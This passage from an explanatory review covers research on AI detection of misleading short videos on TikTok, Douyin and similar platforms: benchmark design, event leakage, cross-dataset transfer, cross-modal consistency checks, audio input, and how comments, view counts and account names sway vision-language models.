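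FakeSV-VLM's prompt makes the shortcut easier to take because it names the event. One event in FakeTT is named "Pfizer CEO Said COVID-19 Vaccines Contain Microchips", which is the whole claim. New TikTok uploads have no such label, so a platform would have to produce one before using the same prompt.

Splitting videos by date also allows the same event to appear in both the training and test sets. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing this split with one that assigns each event to only one set. Qi and colleagues tried both on FakeSV. Their own detector, SV-FEND, scored 81.05% with the split by date and 79.31% when the test contained only new events. Three of the four other detectors also scored higher with the split by date, by 3.3 to 4.1 points, even though it left fewer videos for training. The fourth scored 0.6 points lower.

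The team attributes the higher scores to fake stories that persist for years, some of which come back every autumn around the same festival. Of the 434 events for which the researchers found a debunking video, 39% had new fake videos after it appeared. Fake videos also repeat one another more than real ones do, probably because many witnesses film a real event, whereas people re-edit the same few clips of an invented one.

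Recognising an old hoax is useful to a platform, but detecting a new one is a different ability. SV-FEND's results on the two splits differed by less than the usual variation between test runs, so the detector had learned more than a list of events. FakeSV-VLM is a much larger model and may memorise events better. Its 90.2% comes from the split by date, so it should not be taken as the model's accuracy on new stories.

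#### New topics in the same collection

Guo and colleagues sorted the videos into nine topics and tested detectors on topics left out of their training. Their own detector, DOCTOR, scored between 77% and 94% on FakeSV's topics. The simple average, 83%, is close to the 85% it reached in an ordinary test. On FakeTT's topics, it scored between 70% and 88%.

Politics was the hardest topic on FakeTT and almost the hardest on FakeSV. FakingRecipe, an older detector, scored only 56% on political videos in FakeTT. Some of the differences between topics may come from the mix of labels, because it is easier to score well on a topic where nearly all the videos are fake than on one with equal numbers of real and fake videos.

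The researchers suggest that one reason a detector can fail on a new topic is that it relies on cues it learned from another. In political news, a logo often belongs to an established broadcaster, so a detector can learn to treat logos as a sign that a video is real. In health advertising, both honest and dishonest videos carry product logos, so relying on logos leads to mistakes.

### What a "fake" label leaves out

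Suppose a test contains 80 fake videos with out-of-context footage and 20 with bad reasoning. A detector that catches all the out-of-context videos and none of the others has a recall of 80%, and so does one that catches 80% of each kind. Braun and colleagues criticise the field for relying on real-or-fake labels even when researchers designed the detector for one deceptive strategy, such as a mismatch between pictures and words.

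WildFakeBench goes some way towards solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues report how OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, did on each type of deception:

| Type of deception | Correctly flagged by GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| AI-generated content | 94.5 |
| Exaggerated narration | 84.5 |
| Faulty logic | 79.3 |
| Misinterpreted knowledge | 77.0 |
| Invented event | 72.5 |
| Offensive content | 69.4 |
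| Unrelated real clips combined into a false story | 66.7 |
| Altered text | 58.5 |
| Altered audio | 32.7 |
| Altered video | 16.2 |

The average score is 65.1%, but GPT-4o missed five in six videos with altered footage. The model received no sound, which helps to explain its low score for altered audio. Only misleading videos have a type, so these scores in effect measure recall, the share of misleading videos that the model caught. A model that flagged every video would score 100%, so the scores are not comparable with the accuracy figures for FakeSV and FakeTT.

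An average can also hide large changes in what a model detects. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 55.5% when it answered directly and 55.3% when it was told to describe the objects and events first. But the step-by-step prompt raised its recall on altered video from 13% to 45% and lowered its recall on AI-generated content from 91% to 56%.

The definition of "misleading" varies too. WildFakeBench counts hate speech and personal attacks as types of deception, and its prompt includes an instruction to flag offensive content. A video can be offensive without containing anything false, so this part of the score is closer to a measure of general moderation. Li and colleagues labelled personal stories and unverifiable claims "ambiguous" in VESV, their set of 603 TikTok videos, and then counted them together with the fakes in their results. FakeSV's annotators would have discarded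 such clips, and TikTok's rules allow many of them.

Even within FakeTT, "real" can mean only that the footage is authentic, so a video with that label may still mislead viewers. Wang and colleagues discuss a clip about US President Joe Biden using a teleprompter in an interview. They say the footage is real but the claim takes it out of context to suggest deception, and they treat "real" as the correct answer. If their description is accurate, a detector that called the clip misleading would be marked wrong. The correct answer was "fake" for a clip that was presented as the 2019 White Island eruption in New Zealand but showed another volcano.

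The same team labelled 100 FakeTT test videos by hand to see whether FakeSV-VLM could identify the false part. The model correctly classified 82 of them as real or as having false video, false text or both. This is better evidence than a single accuracy figure, but the test covers only 44 fake videos and does not distinguish, for example, a false statement from a misleading selection of facts.

### Six transfers between collections

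A stricter test is to train a detector on one collection and try it on another. Lang and colleagues did this in every direction among FakeSV, FakeTT and FVC, an older collection of mostly YouTube videos from 2016 to 2018. No event appears in more than one collection. They then tested RADAR, their method for adapting a detector to new videos without new human labels.

| Trained on | Tested on | No adaptation (%) | With RADAR (%) | Same answer for every video (%) |
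|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeTT | FakeSV | 62.5 | 67.6 | 50.1 |
| FVC | FakeSV | 59.0 | 66.9 | 50.1 |
| FakeSV | FakeTT | 59.7 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
| FVC | FakeTT | 61.9 | 65.5 | 58.9 |
| FakeTT | FVC | 56.6 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| FakeSV | FVC | 63.9 | 66.7 | 59.1 |

Without adaptation, the detector averaged 60.6%. On FakeTT it did only slightly better than a program that always answered "fake", and in one of the two transfers to FVC it did worse than such a program.

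Separate papers tested FakingRecipe within and across collections, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how much a detector's score falls on an unfamiliar collection. On FakeSV, FakingRecipe scored 84.7% after training on the same collection but 62.5% after training on FakeTT. On FakeTT, its score fell from 79.3% to 61.1% when it was trained on FakeSV instead. ExMRD did better than FakingRecipe within each collection, but its score on FakeSV dropped from 86.9% to 50.5% when it was trained on FakeTT, about the same as random guessing. A high score on one collection is therefore a poor guide to which detector will do best on another.

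FakeSV and FakeTT differ in language, platform, period and news events, so the results cannot show which difference hurts performance most. Transfers between FakeTT and FVC also went badly, although both are in English, so language is not the only cause. The detector that Lang and colleagues adapted is a small network that uses features from older image and text models. A fine-tuned vision-language model might lose less performance, but none was tested in these transfers.

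#### How RADAR adapts

RADAR uses new videos about which the detector is confident to help with those about which it is unsure. It measures uncertainty with entropy. If *p* is the probability that the detector gives to "fake", the entropy is:

H = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Entropy peaks at 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0.20 at 0.95. In all six transfers, the detector made more mistakes on videos where its predictions had higher entropy, so its confidence helped indicate how likely it was to be right, even on unfamiliar material.

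For each new video, RADAR finds similar ones among those that arrived recently and keeps those with low entropy. It adjusts the detector to bring its internal representation of the new video closer to those of the videos it kept. It also gives the new video a provisional label by averaging the detector's probability that the video is fake with the mean probability for these similar videos. If the detector's probability is 0.45 and the mean for the similar videos is 0.90, the average is 0.675 and the provisional label is "fake". The detector trains briefly on these labels before it gives its final answer.

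RADAR raised the detector's accuracy by 5.2 points on average, to 65.8%. If the detector lost about as much in the transfers as FakingRecipe did, RADAR recovered roughly a quarter of the loss. In a more realistic test, where videos arrived one event at a time, the average gain was 3.6 points.

RADAR works partly because clips about the same event mostly share a label. If nearly all clips about a story are fake, copying the label of similar clips is usually right. But this step could mislabel a debunking video as fake, because the clips most similar to it would be the fakes it corrects. FakeSV's real-or-fake test excludes debunking videos, so its scores don't reflect any such errors.

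### When the content changes and when the rules change

In all of these tests, the videos change but the task is still to judge whether they are true. Platforms also change their rules, which can change the correct decision about the same video. In *AdDriftBench*, Song, Zeng and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Kuaishou, separate changes in content from changes in rules. The test uses 3,480 short video advertisements, 2,280 of which represent changes in content. It covers compliance with the platform's rules in general, not only misinformation.

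Here, "data drift" means a change in the videos, and "label drift" means a change in the review guidelines. If *x* is a video and *y* is the correct decision, data drift changes P(*x*), the mix of incoming videos, while label drift changes P(*y* | *x*), the correct decision for a given video. Uploaders adapt to review, so data drift continues even when the rules stay the same.

A model needs different fixes when misleading videos change and when the platform's rules change. If a model has learned to recognise advertisements for herbal tea as a diabetes cure and sellers switch to mushroom powder, the old labels are still correct, but the model needs new examples. If the platform decides to allow herbal remedies that carry a warning, some of the old labels become wrong, and training on more of them would teach the model an outdated rule. This distinction matters for systems such as ByteDance's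 UNIVID-Lite, which learned the rules from past decisions.

Research on related tasks suggests that vision-language models are vulnerable to changes in both the style of content and the moderation policy. *Drifting Away from Truth* found that the stylistic variety of AI-generated news disrupts models that detect misinformation, although the study is not specific to short video. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, which deals with harmful images in general, found that moderation models fit the policy they were trained on too closely and fail to generalise to new ones.

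To find out whether a model is doing badly because the rules changed or because the videos did, a platform can keep an old sample of videos and relabel it under the new rules. If the model's answers still match the old labels but not the new ones, the rules now differ from those it learned. If the model does well on the old sample under both sets of labels but badly on this month's uploads, the content has changed.

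## What do the pictures and sound add to the words?

Many detectors look for a conflict between a video's words, pictures and sound. This can expose some out-of-context footage, but a clip with a false date may contain no conflict. Pictures and sound also hold evidence that a transcript leaves out, such as a street sign or a sarcastic tone. Models don't always do better with this extra evidence, and in one test the pictures made some of them more likely to treat the content as true.

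### Looking for a mismatch

In an honest news clip, the caption and the speaker usually describe the event the camera recorded. Someone who attaches a false story to existing footage has to write new words, which may not match the pictures. Consistency checks look for such mismatches. *Consistency-aware Fake Videos Detection on Short Video Platforms* (2025) introduces a detector in which a multimodal model supplies provisional labels. The system then compares pictures, text and sound in pairs to see whether they match in meaning and emotion.

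Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, list five kinds of mismatch:

- People and places: a caption about thousands of protesters in Paris, with footage of a small rally in another city.
- Events: a caption about violent clashes, with footage of a peaceful gathering.
- Emotion: a tragic story with cheerful music.
- Timing: a dubbed voice or a sound effect that does not line up with the pictures.
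- Style: a sensational caption on an ordinary scene.

The first two are direct evidence of whether a claim is true. The other three are weaker because they are also common in honest videos.

### A flood clip with the wrong date

Floods and mudslides struck Nepal on the morning of 26 August 2026. Borkotoky (2026) reports in *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* that at least 616 people died and that the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. A day later, Nicholas's fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, found that clips on Facebook were either AI-generated or showed floods in other countries.

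Suppose that someone uploaded a clip that day with the caption "Flood in Nepal this morning". What a consistency check can find depends on the footage:

| What the clip contains | Conflict inside the clip |
|---|---|
| A dry street | The pictures contradict "flood" |
| A flood, with shop signs in Portuguese | The signs contradict "Nepal" |
| A flood, with a reporter naming a river in Pakistan | The speech contradicts "Nepal" |
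| A flood in Nepal two years earlier | None |

The model needs a frame in which the Portuguese signs are legible, and it needs the soundtrack or a transcript to catch the reporter's words. But the footage from two years earlier does show a flood in Nepal. Only the words "this morning" are false, and nothing in the clip contradicts them unless the camera recorded a date.

A more capable model would not solve this problem by analysing the video more closely. If a witness to the earlier flood had posted the same footage with the same caption on the day it happened, the post would have been true. A detector that receives only words, pictures and sound gets identical input from both posts, so it has to give them the same score and will be wrong about one of them. Adding the upload date would help only if the model also had information about when the flood in the footage took place.

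After the Nepal disaster, people shared a clip of an elephant rescuing a man from floodwater. Full Fact's *Clip of elephant rescuing man does not show this week's flood* (2026) found that the clip was already online several weeks before the disaster. The decisive evidence was an earlier copy, which analysing the clip alone could not have revealed.

According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), out-of-context images are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle. The paper also cites research in which people found a false claim more credible with a picture than as text alone, and a written rebuttal did not fully remove the added credibility.

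Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, built a test entirely from videos that need outside evidence. Professional editors and researchers produced 222 misleading clips, some of which present real footage as coming from a different time or place. The team revised or discarded any clip whose deception GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify from the video alone, so the results cannot be used to estimate how common such videos are. Searching helped with false context in particular. When GPT-5.5 could look for related videos online, it identified 88% of the false points in the false-context clips, although it fully explained only 43% of the whole set.

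### Opposite patterns in real and fake videos

Tian and colleagues measured agreement in FakeSV and FakeTT, the Chinese and English test sets, with a detector called MAGIC3. Separate programs turn a video's text, key frames and sound into lists of numbers. For each pair, such as text and pictures, the detector then computes a score between 0 and 1:

agreement = σ(**w** · [**a**; **b**] + *k*)

Here **a** and **b** are the two lists, which the detector joins end to end. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *k*, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

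Text and sound agreed much more in fake videos than in real ones, with average scores of 0.88 against 0.50 on FakeSV and 0.77 against 0.39 on FakeTT. Text and pictures agreed less in fake videos than in real ones in both collections, with fakes averaging 0.16 on FakeSV and 0.31 on FakeTT. Agreement between pictures and sound was the same for real and fake videos.

The researchers' explanation is that people make cheap fakes by taking existing footage, in which picture and sound already fit, and adding a caption or voiceover that matches its mood but not its content. The program that processes the sound extracts emotion rather than words. High agreement between text and sound therefore means, for example, that an alarming caption has an alarming soundtrack, not that the speech supports the caption.

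Nobody rated how well each video's text, pictures and sound agree. Part of the training taught the detector to match text, pictures and sound from the same video and to separate them from those of other videos. But it learned mainly by trying to tell fake videos from real ones, so a score may reflect any difference that helps with that task. Tian and colleagues describe the scores as learned signals, not as a measure of factual truth. The text-picture scores of fakes also vary widely, with standard deviations (0.27 on FakeSV and 0.35 on FakeTT) larger than the averages, so some fakes must have had text and pictures that fitted well.

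MAGIC3 reached 86.7% accuracy on FakeSV and 85.0% on FakeTT. Without the component that computes the agreement scores, accuracy fell by 1.8 points on FakeSV and 3.0 points on FakeTT, or nine of FakeTT's 299 test videos, so the explicit scores account for a small part of the detector's accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that MAGIC3 may fail when the words, pictures and sound all support the same false claim, as they would in the clip of the earlier Nepal flood.

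Doubtful cases can go to a larger model. When the team passed the hardest quarter of the videos to FakeSV-VLM, the fine-tuned vision-language model, accuracy rose to 90.9% on FakeSV and 89.5% on FakeTT, slightly higher than with FakeSV-VLM alone. The paper reports that the combined system is 18 to 27 times as fast as the large model. That is hard to reconcile with the design, because if the large model still processes a quarter of the videos on the same hardware, the combined system can be at most four times as fast.

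### Eight models and five kinds of input

In *Probing Multimodal Large Language Models on Cognitive Biases in Chinese Short-Video Misinformation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the same videos in different forms to find out what each part of a video contributes. They used 200 clips from Douyin and Kuaishou about health, food and household products, half of them misleading. They collected the misleading clips by tracing 100 cases from professional fact-checking channels back to the original videos. For the true clips, they searched for videos that made verified claims from Piyao, a Chinese rumour-refuting site. Of the misleading clips, 55 rely on faulty logic, 29 on invented claims and 16 on flawed experiments.

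The eight models date from November 2024 to July 2025 and are no longer current. They are OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Thinking. Each received five kinds of input in turn:

- the video's main claim, which a person had written out
- the on-screen text
- the transcript
- frames, one every two seconds up to a maximum of 32
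- frames and transcript together.

People corrected the transcripts and on-screen text, so recognition errors should have had little effect. None of these inputs included likes or account badges, which the team tested separately.

The models rated each video from 1 (confident that it is factual) to 7 (confident that it is misinformation), with 4 as the neutral point. The researchers converted each rating *r* into a belief score:

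- misleading video: 100 × max((*r* − 4) / 3, 0)
- true video: 100 × max((4 − *r*) / 3, 0)

For a misleading clip about a herbal diabetes cure, a rating of 7 earns 100 points, a 6 earns 67, and a 4 or lower earns nothing. The score depends on confidence as well as correctness, so it is not a percentage of right answers. A model that rated every misleading video 5 and every true one 3 would judge them all correctly but score only 33, while a model that answered 7 every time would score 50.

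These are the averages for the eight models:

| Input | Misleading videos | True videos | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 66.2 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| Frames and transcript | 48.9 | 62.7 | 55.8 |
| Frames | 45.5 | 65.1 | 55.3 |
| On-screen text | 47.8 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| Transcript | 41.9 | 50.0 | 45.9 |

The models did best with the claim alone because a person had already picked out the statement to check. In a one-minute video about herbal tea, a model has to find that statement among greetings, anecdotes and a demonstration, whereas a hand-written claim says only "this tea cures diabetes". A platform cannot have a person write a claim for every upload, so the 65.3 is a reference point and not a forecast of how well moderation would work. The full video did have one advantage, in that the models' explanations identified the real error more completely with frames and transcript than with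 the claim alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the eight models in the test, graded those explanations.

Frames alone and on-screen text alone gave almost the same average, so much of the frames' value may come from the writing in them. The transcript probably did worst partly because some videos contain no speech, so their transcripts were empty.

Adding frames to a transcript improved the scores of seven of the eight models. Adding a transcript to frames improved only three and made five worse, including the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 79.7 to 71.5. Adding on-screen text to the frames and transcript improved all five models tested, by 0.8 to 2.9 points. The largest gain, GPT-4o's rise from 59.3 to 62.2, could be chance, because its score ranged from 60.0 to 62.5 in five repeat runs without the on-screen text.

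#### More trusting with pictures

The results for Alibaba's models are not apparent from the averages. With the transcript alone, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 61.0 on true videos and 15.7 on misleading ones. With frames alone, it scored 89.0 on true videos and 0.0 on misleading ones, meaning that it did not rate any misleading video above neutral.

Qwen-VL-Max scored 49.0 on misleading videos when it had only the transcript and 21.7 when it also had the frames. Its score on true videos rose from 61.3 to 80.0. The frames had made it more likely to judge any video true. One possible reason is that the frames often show the demonstration that a speaker offers as proof, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. The frames did not have this effect on every model, and on average, adding them to the transcript raised the score on misleading videos by seven points.

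### When the words win

A model may also give too little weight to the pictures and too much to the words. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) used 620 clips, none of them chosen to test misinformation, in which the transcript points to the wrong answer. Three vision-language models answered correctly for 61% to 69% of the clips when given only the muted video, but for only 13% to 22% when also given the transcript. The clips were deliberately chosen to be hard, so these figures don't show how often this happens on a platform. They are still relevant to out-of-context footage, where the pictures may be authentic but the words misleading. A model that relies more on the words than the pictures could miss the conflict that a consistency check is meant to find.

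Newer models still gain little from combining text and video. *What Does the Model See?* (Pipal, Vogel and Wack, 2026) tested six open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, on 603 German-language TikTok news videos. The models had to describe the news, for instance by deciding whether a story was about a conflict, but not judge whether it was true. Three models did better with extracted text and three with video. The two inputs led to different mistakes, so combining them could in principle have corrected some, but it usually brought little improvement over the better input. The two Gemma models could transcribe English speech but rarely detected music.

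#### An added image makes a story easier to share

*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, for the 2026 social media research conference ICWSM) examines sharing rather than detection. The researchers collected 250 true and 250 false political news items from PolitiFact, each with its original image. Four small, older models estimated how likely a fictional social media user would be to repost each item, once with the image and once without. The researchers varied the user's personality and background and converted the models' answers into a rate of "yes" decisions.

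| Model | Increase with image, false news (%) | Increase with image, true news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 21.2 | 8.3 |
| All four | 14.5 | 5.3 |

These increases are relative, so a 14.5% rise would take a model that shares 40% of false items without images to about 46%. The models were still more willing to share true news than false, but adding images narrowed the difference. A blank image had no significant effect, so the increase came from what the pictures showed.

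The result comes from a different task than moderation, and from still photographs rather than videos. A model might also predict that people will share an item without believing it. The result is still a reason to test a moderation model with and without the pictures, because an image can make a false story more appealing without adding any evidence for it.

### What a transcript leaves out

Many moderation systems receive sound only as a transcript. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, describe how TikTok built a model that processes the sound directly, and they identify two kinds of mistake that a transcript can cause:

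- A missed violation. The evidence is in a noise or a tone of voice, and speech recognition drops it.
- A wrongful action. The transcript preserves words that look dangerous, but the voice and the pictures show that the speaker means no harm.

A comedian who says "throw away your insulin" in a mocking voice produces the same transcript as a seller who means it. A model that detects the mocking tone in the audio is less likely to flag the comedian's video by mistake.

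TikTok tested the model on sexual and violent content, not on misinformation. One version received the transcript and the others received the sound itself, but all had the same accompanying information. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of violations in the test, which was 0.12 for sexual content and 0.08 for violence.

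| Input | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Sound, rest of the model unchanged | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Sound, whole model adapted | 0.554 | 0.580 |

The full improvement is larger than chance would explain for sexual content, but the uncertainty ranges overlap for violence. More than half of each gain came from adapting the rest of the model. The comparison also does not separate the value of tone and background noise from the value of avoiding transcription errors. False health claims usually depend on what the speaker says, so the benefit could be smaller for misinformation, though satire is a likely exception.

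Better transcription did not improve moderation either. In another comparison, a model trained on a mix with more audio reasoning tasks scored 0.565 on sexual content, while a model trained on a different mix made fewer speech recognition errors but scored 0.459.

#### How filtering thins out languages

TikTok's developers do not train on everything that users upload. They filter out recordings with poor sound, doubtful transcripts or other defects, and Ye and colleagues warn that such filters remove more material in some languages than in others. If *p*(*x*) is the share of one kind of video in the uploads and *S*(*x*) is the chance that it survives the filters, its share of the training data is:

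*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *S*(*x*) / (average *S* over all uploads)

In an invented example, a language accounts for 10% of uploads, and the filters keep 10% of its videos and 50% of all others. Out of every 100 uploads, they keep one video in that language and 45 in the rest, so its share drops from 10% to about 2%. The developers can give the remaining videos more weight in training, but they can't recover a kind of video that the filters removed completely.

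The model's speech recognition accuracy varies widely by language. Its error rate averages 13.5% across 18 languages but is 45.5% in Arabic, about twice that of a small Gemma model. A good average therefore gives little assurance about moderation in Arabic. The paper does not establish that filtering caused the high error rate in Arabic.

### Pointing to the misleading moment

A moderator could check a flagged video faster if the model marked the false sentence or the altered frames. *A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GroundLie360, a dataset that tests whether models can do this. It contains 2,044 videos under five minutes long, 1,049 of them fake, from stories that Snopes had checked. Two annotators marked the misleading part of each fake, and a third settled disagreements about its type.

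Most false segments start near the beginning of the video and last less than half its length. Misleading cuts are spread more evenly and often come at the end, where somebody has trimmed the clip. In a manipulated picture, the altered area usually covers less than a quarter of the frame.

The team's own system, FakeMark, decides whether a video is fake, then which of six types of falsehood it contains, and then where they are. It uses GPT-4o-mini for text and InternVL-8B, an open vision-language model, for 16 frames, with no training on the task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

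| Type of falsehood | Recognising the type (%) | Locating it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False title | 53.0 | 39.6 |
| Computer-generated or altered imagery | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Title that the video does not support | 32.8 | 18.0 |
| False speech | 29.8 | 12.0 |
| Title that the video contradicts | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| Misleading cut | 10.5 | 2.4 |

The second column counts words for text and speech but frames for cuts and altered imagery, so the scores are only roughly comparable. They are low partly because mistakes accumulate, since FakeMark never looks for the false part of a fake video that it has classified as real. Both models are now old. Still, the contradiction between title and video, the mismatch that consistency checks depend on, was among the hardest things for the system to recognise.

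Locating false speech is also difficult for detectors trained specifically to do it. In *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts*, Matos, Lima and colleagues (2026) matched 2,355 false claims by Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro to the moments he made them in 538 recordings, many far longer than a short video. Their best classifier, which used only transcripts, reached an average F1 of 68% over false and other segments. Its precision on false segments was 43%, so most of the segments it flagged for a moderator would contain no known false claim.

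Missing context explains part of the difficulty. In one segment, the speaker says only that "he" built three hydroelectric plants abroad, and a fact-checker had to add that "he" was Bolsonaro's rival Lula. When Matos and colleagues replaced the transcribed claims with the fact-checkers' edited versions, the best average F1 rose to 81%. Some of that gain may be artificial, because only the false claims had been edited, and a classifier could have learned to recognise the fact-checkers' writing style.

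## Do likes, comments and account badges help the model or mislead it?

Comments and account details can help a model detect deception that the video itself doesn't reveal. For example, an old flood clip captioned as today's may contain no sign of the deception, but a viewer who recognises the footage can say so in a comment, and the account that posted it may have a suspicious profile. The same information can also mislead a model, because some models rate a false claim as more credible when it comes with a reputable name.

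Platforms also use audience signals to decide which videos to review first and to judge whether moderation is working. View counts help set priorities, but a fall in user reports or a rise in viewing time doesn't show that fewer videos are false.

### What comments reveal

One video in FakeSV, the Chinese test set, had a title about Covid-19 patients jumping into the sea, but a viewer commented that the footage was a few years old. Qi and colleagues found comments expressing doubt, such as "Really?" or "Fake!", on 18% of the fake videos and 4% of the real ones.

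Such a comment is a useful clue but a poor reason to remove a video. If these rates held for 1,000 videos, 100 of them misleading, a system that flagged every video with a comment expressing doubt would catch 18 misleading videos and wrongly flag 36 others. Its precision would be 33% and its recall 18%.

Comments did little for Qi and colleagues' detector, SV-FEND. Its accuracy was 79.3% with comments and 79.1% without them, a difference far smaller than the usual variation between test runs. This may be because many videos have no comments, including 32% of the fake videos and 25% of the real ones in FakeSV. Detectors that used only comments reached 63% to 64% accuracy, while one that used only the title and on-screen text reached 77%.

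Other research gives mixed results. Of the 51 papers that Braun and colleagues reviewed, 16 use comments, likes or other audience reactions, but most don't check whether people react differently to false videos. One team that did check found that fake videos gathered fewer comments over time on YouTube but not on Facebook. A detector trained on YouTube could therefore learn a pattern that fails elsewhere. Another team found titles and descriptions more useful than comments.

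Comments can also mislead a detector. One paper in the review found that they create spurious correlations between common keywords and the labels "real" and "fake". For example, if many fake earthquake videos in the training data have comments offering prayers, a detector may flag a real earthquake video as fake because its viewers offer prayers too.

#### Late and open to manipulation

Comments arrive only after people have watched, so TikTok's automated check before publication can't use them. They can help with a later review, but by then the video has reached some of the people moderation was supposed to protect.

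People can also organise to influence them. SV-FEND gives each comment a weight based on its likes:

weight = (likes on this comment + 1) / (likes on all comments + number of comments)

Suppose a video has three comments. One says "Fake!" and has 97 likes, and the other two have none. The first comment gets a weight of 98/100, so it almost completely determines what the detector learns from the comments. This makes sense if 97 viewers independently recognised old footage, but a group could also discredit a true report by agreeing to like the same comment. A seller of herbal tea could promote invented stories of recovery in the same way.

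### Who posted the video

Information about the uploader separates real news from fake more clearly than comments do. In one collection that Braun and colleagues describe, 81% of accounts that published real news were verified, compared with 11% of those that published fake news. Li, Xiong and colleagues report figures of 83.9% and 29.4% for FakeSV in *Detecting Fake News in Short Videos Through Multi-View Aggregation*.

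The researchers also found that publishers of fake news have fewer followers but follow more accounts, and that many ask for followers in their captions and profiles. They conclude that most of these publishers are individuals chasing popular topics rather than organised malicious groups.

Their detector has separate components for content, emotion and the publisher. In the publisher component, a language model receives the news text, the comments and account details such as verification level and follower count. It then describes the publisher and considers, for instance, whether the person is trying to gain traffic. Adding this component raised accuracy on FakeSV from 85.2% to 88.4%, or 17 more correct answers in a test of 542 videos. Some of the gain may come from the news text and comments rather than the account details.

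One of their examples shows why the uploader can matter. Two videos used the same footage of Typhoon Lekima, which struck in 2019. One named the typhoon, and the other presented the footage as heavy rain on 6 July 2020. The footage fits both captions, as with the old flood clip from Nepal. An account's profile can make one caption more plausible, but it can't establish the date of the footage.

#### When the label favours the badge

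How researchers define "real" can exaggerate the value of a verified badge. FakeSV's annotators needed an official news report to label a video real, so they would have discarded a passer-by's authentic clip of an event that no news outlet covered. This rule probably increased the share of verified accounts among the publishers of videos labelled real.

*Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) compared 22,479 false news items with 10,000 true ones posted on the Chinese social network Weibo from 2011 to 2016. It counted an item as true only if a verified user had posted it and Weibo's fact-checking committee had not tagged it as false. A detector trained on this collection could learn to label any post without a verification badge as false, without learning anything about the news itself. The researchers did check their data against authentic posts from credible unverified authors.

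A platform rule that flagged every unverified publisher would affect ordinary users most. In FakeSV, it would wrongly flag 16% of those who post real news and miss 29% of those who post fakes. But FakeSV contains only news, much of it from professional outlets. Among all uploads, where most honest people have no badge, the rule would wrongly flag a much larger share.

### Do high view counts make a false video more credible?

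Huang and colleagues tested their expectation that a model would be more likely to treat a false video as true if the video appeared popular.

The test started with figures based on the ten most-liked misleading videos in the study's collection: 10 million views, 550,000 likes, 373,000 shares and 50,000 comments. Scaling these up and down by powers of ten gave nine levels, from 100 views to 10 billion. GPT-4o, o3, Qwen-VL-Max and Qwen2.5-VL received the figures in a sentence added to the prompt. The models judged a written claim in one version of the test and the video's frames and transcript in the other.

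The models' belief scores, which reward confident and correct ratings, went up when misleading videos were highly popular, so popularity did not make the models trust those videos more. The paper still concludes that models show "significant Herd Effects", which contradicts this result, at least if a herd effect means believing something because it is popular.

The researchers suggest that popularity makes a model more confident in its initial judgement, but it may instead make the model more likely to label any video false. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only misleading videos. Repeating it with true videos would help, because scores on those should also rise if popularity increases confidence, but fall if it makes the model more likely to label videos false. In the latter case, a platform that included view counts in its prompts could end up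 removing honest videos because they were popular.

The highest level, ten billion views, is also unrealistic. It is more than one view for every person on Earth, and a model might treat such a number as a sign that something is wrong.

### What an account's name does to the verdict

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had all eight models judge the hand-written claim for each video, with one added sentence identifying the account that uploaded it. The prompt did not mention badges, and the researchers used Douyin's verification categories only to sort the results. The experiment therefore tests the effect of account names, some of which belong to well-known institutions.

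The table shows the average belief scores. "Organisation" covers government agencies, state-affiliated media and non-profit groups.

| Account type | Misleading, name hidden | Misleading, name shown | True, name hidden | True, name shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 72.0 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Verified individual | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.2 | 57.2 |
| Verified business | 61.5 | 61.8 | 76.3 | 81.7 |
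| Verified organisation | 47.1 | 36.8 | 61.4 | 71.5 |

With names shown, the models scored 73.0 on misleading videos from unverified accounts and only 36.8 on those from verified organisations, a gap of about 36 points. The gap was still 25 points when the names were hidden, so showing them added only about 11 points. The organisations' false claims must also have been harder to recognise for other reasons. For example, they may have been more technical or closer to the truth.

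Even those 11 points are based on very few videos, as the spacing of the published scores implies that only six of the 100 misleading videos came from verified organisations. With six videos, changing one rating by one point on the seven-point scale can move a model's score by 5.6 points. The effect also varied widely between models. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Thinking lost 28 points on these videos when given the names and o3 lost 22, while the scores of Alibaba's two models did not change.

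Showing the names also raised scores on true videos from organisations by 10 points, almost exactly as much as it lowered scores on their misleading videos. A reputable name made the models more likely to believe a claim, whether or not it was true. Across all 200 videos, showing the names raised the average score from 65.3 to 68.1.

#### Shuffling the names

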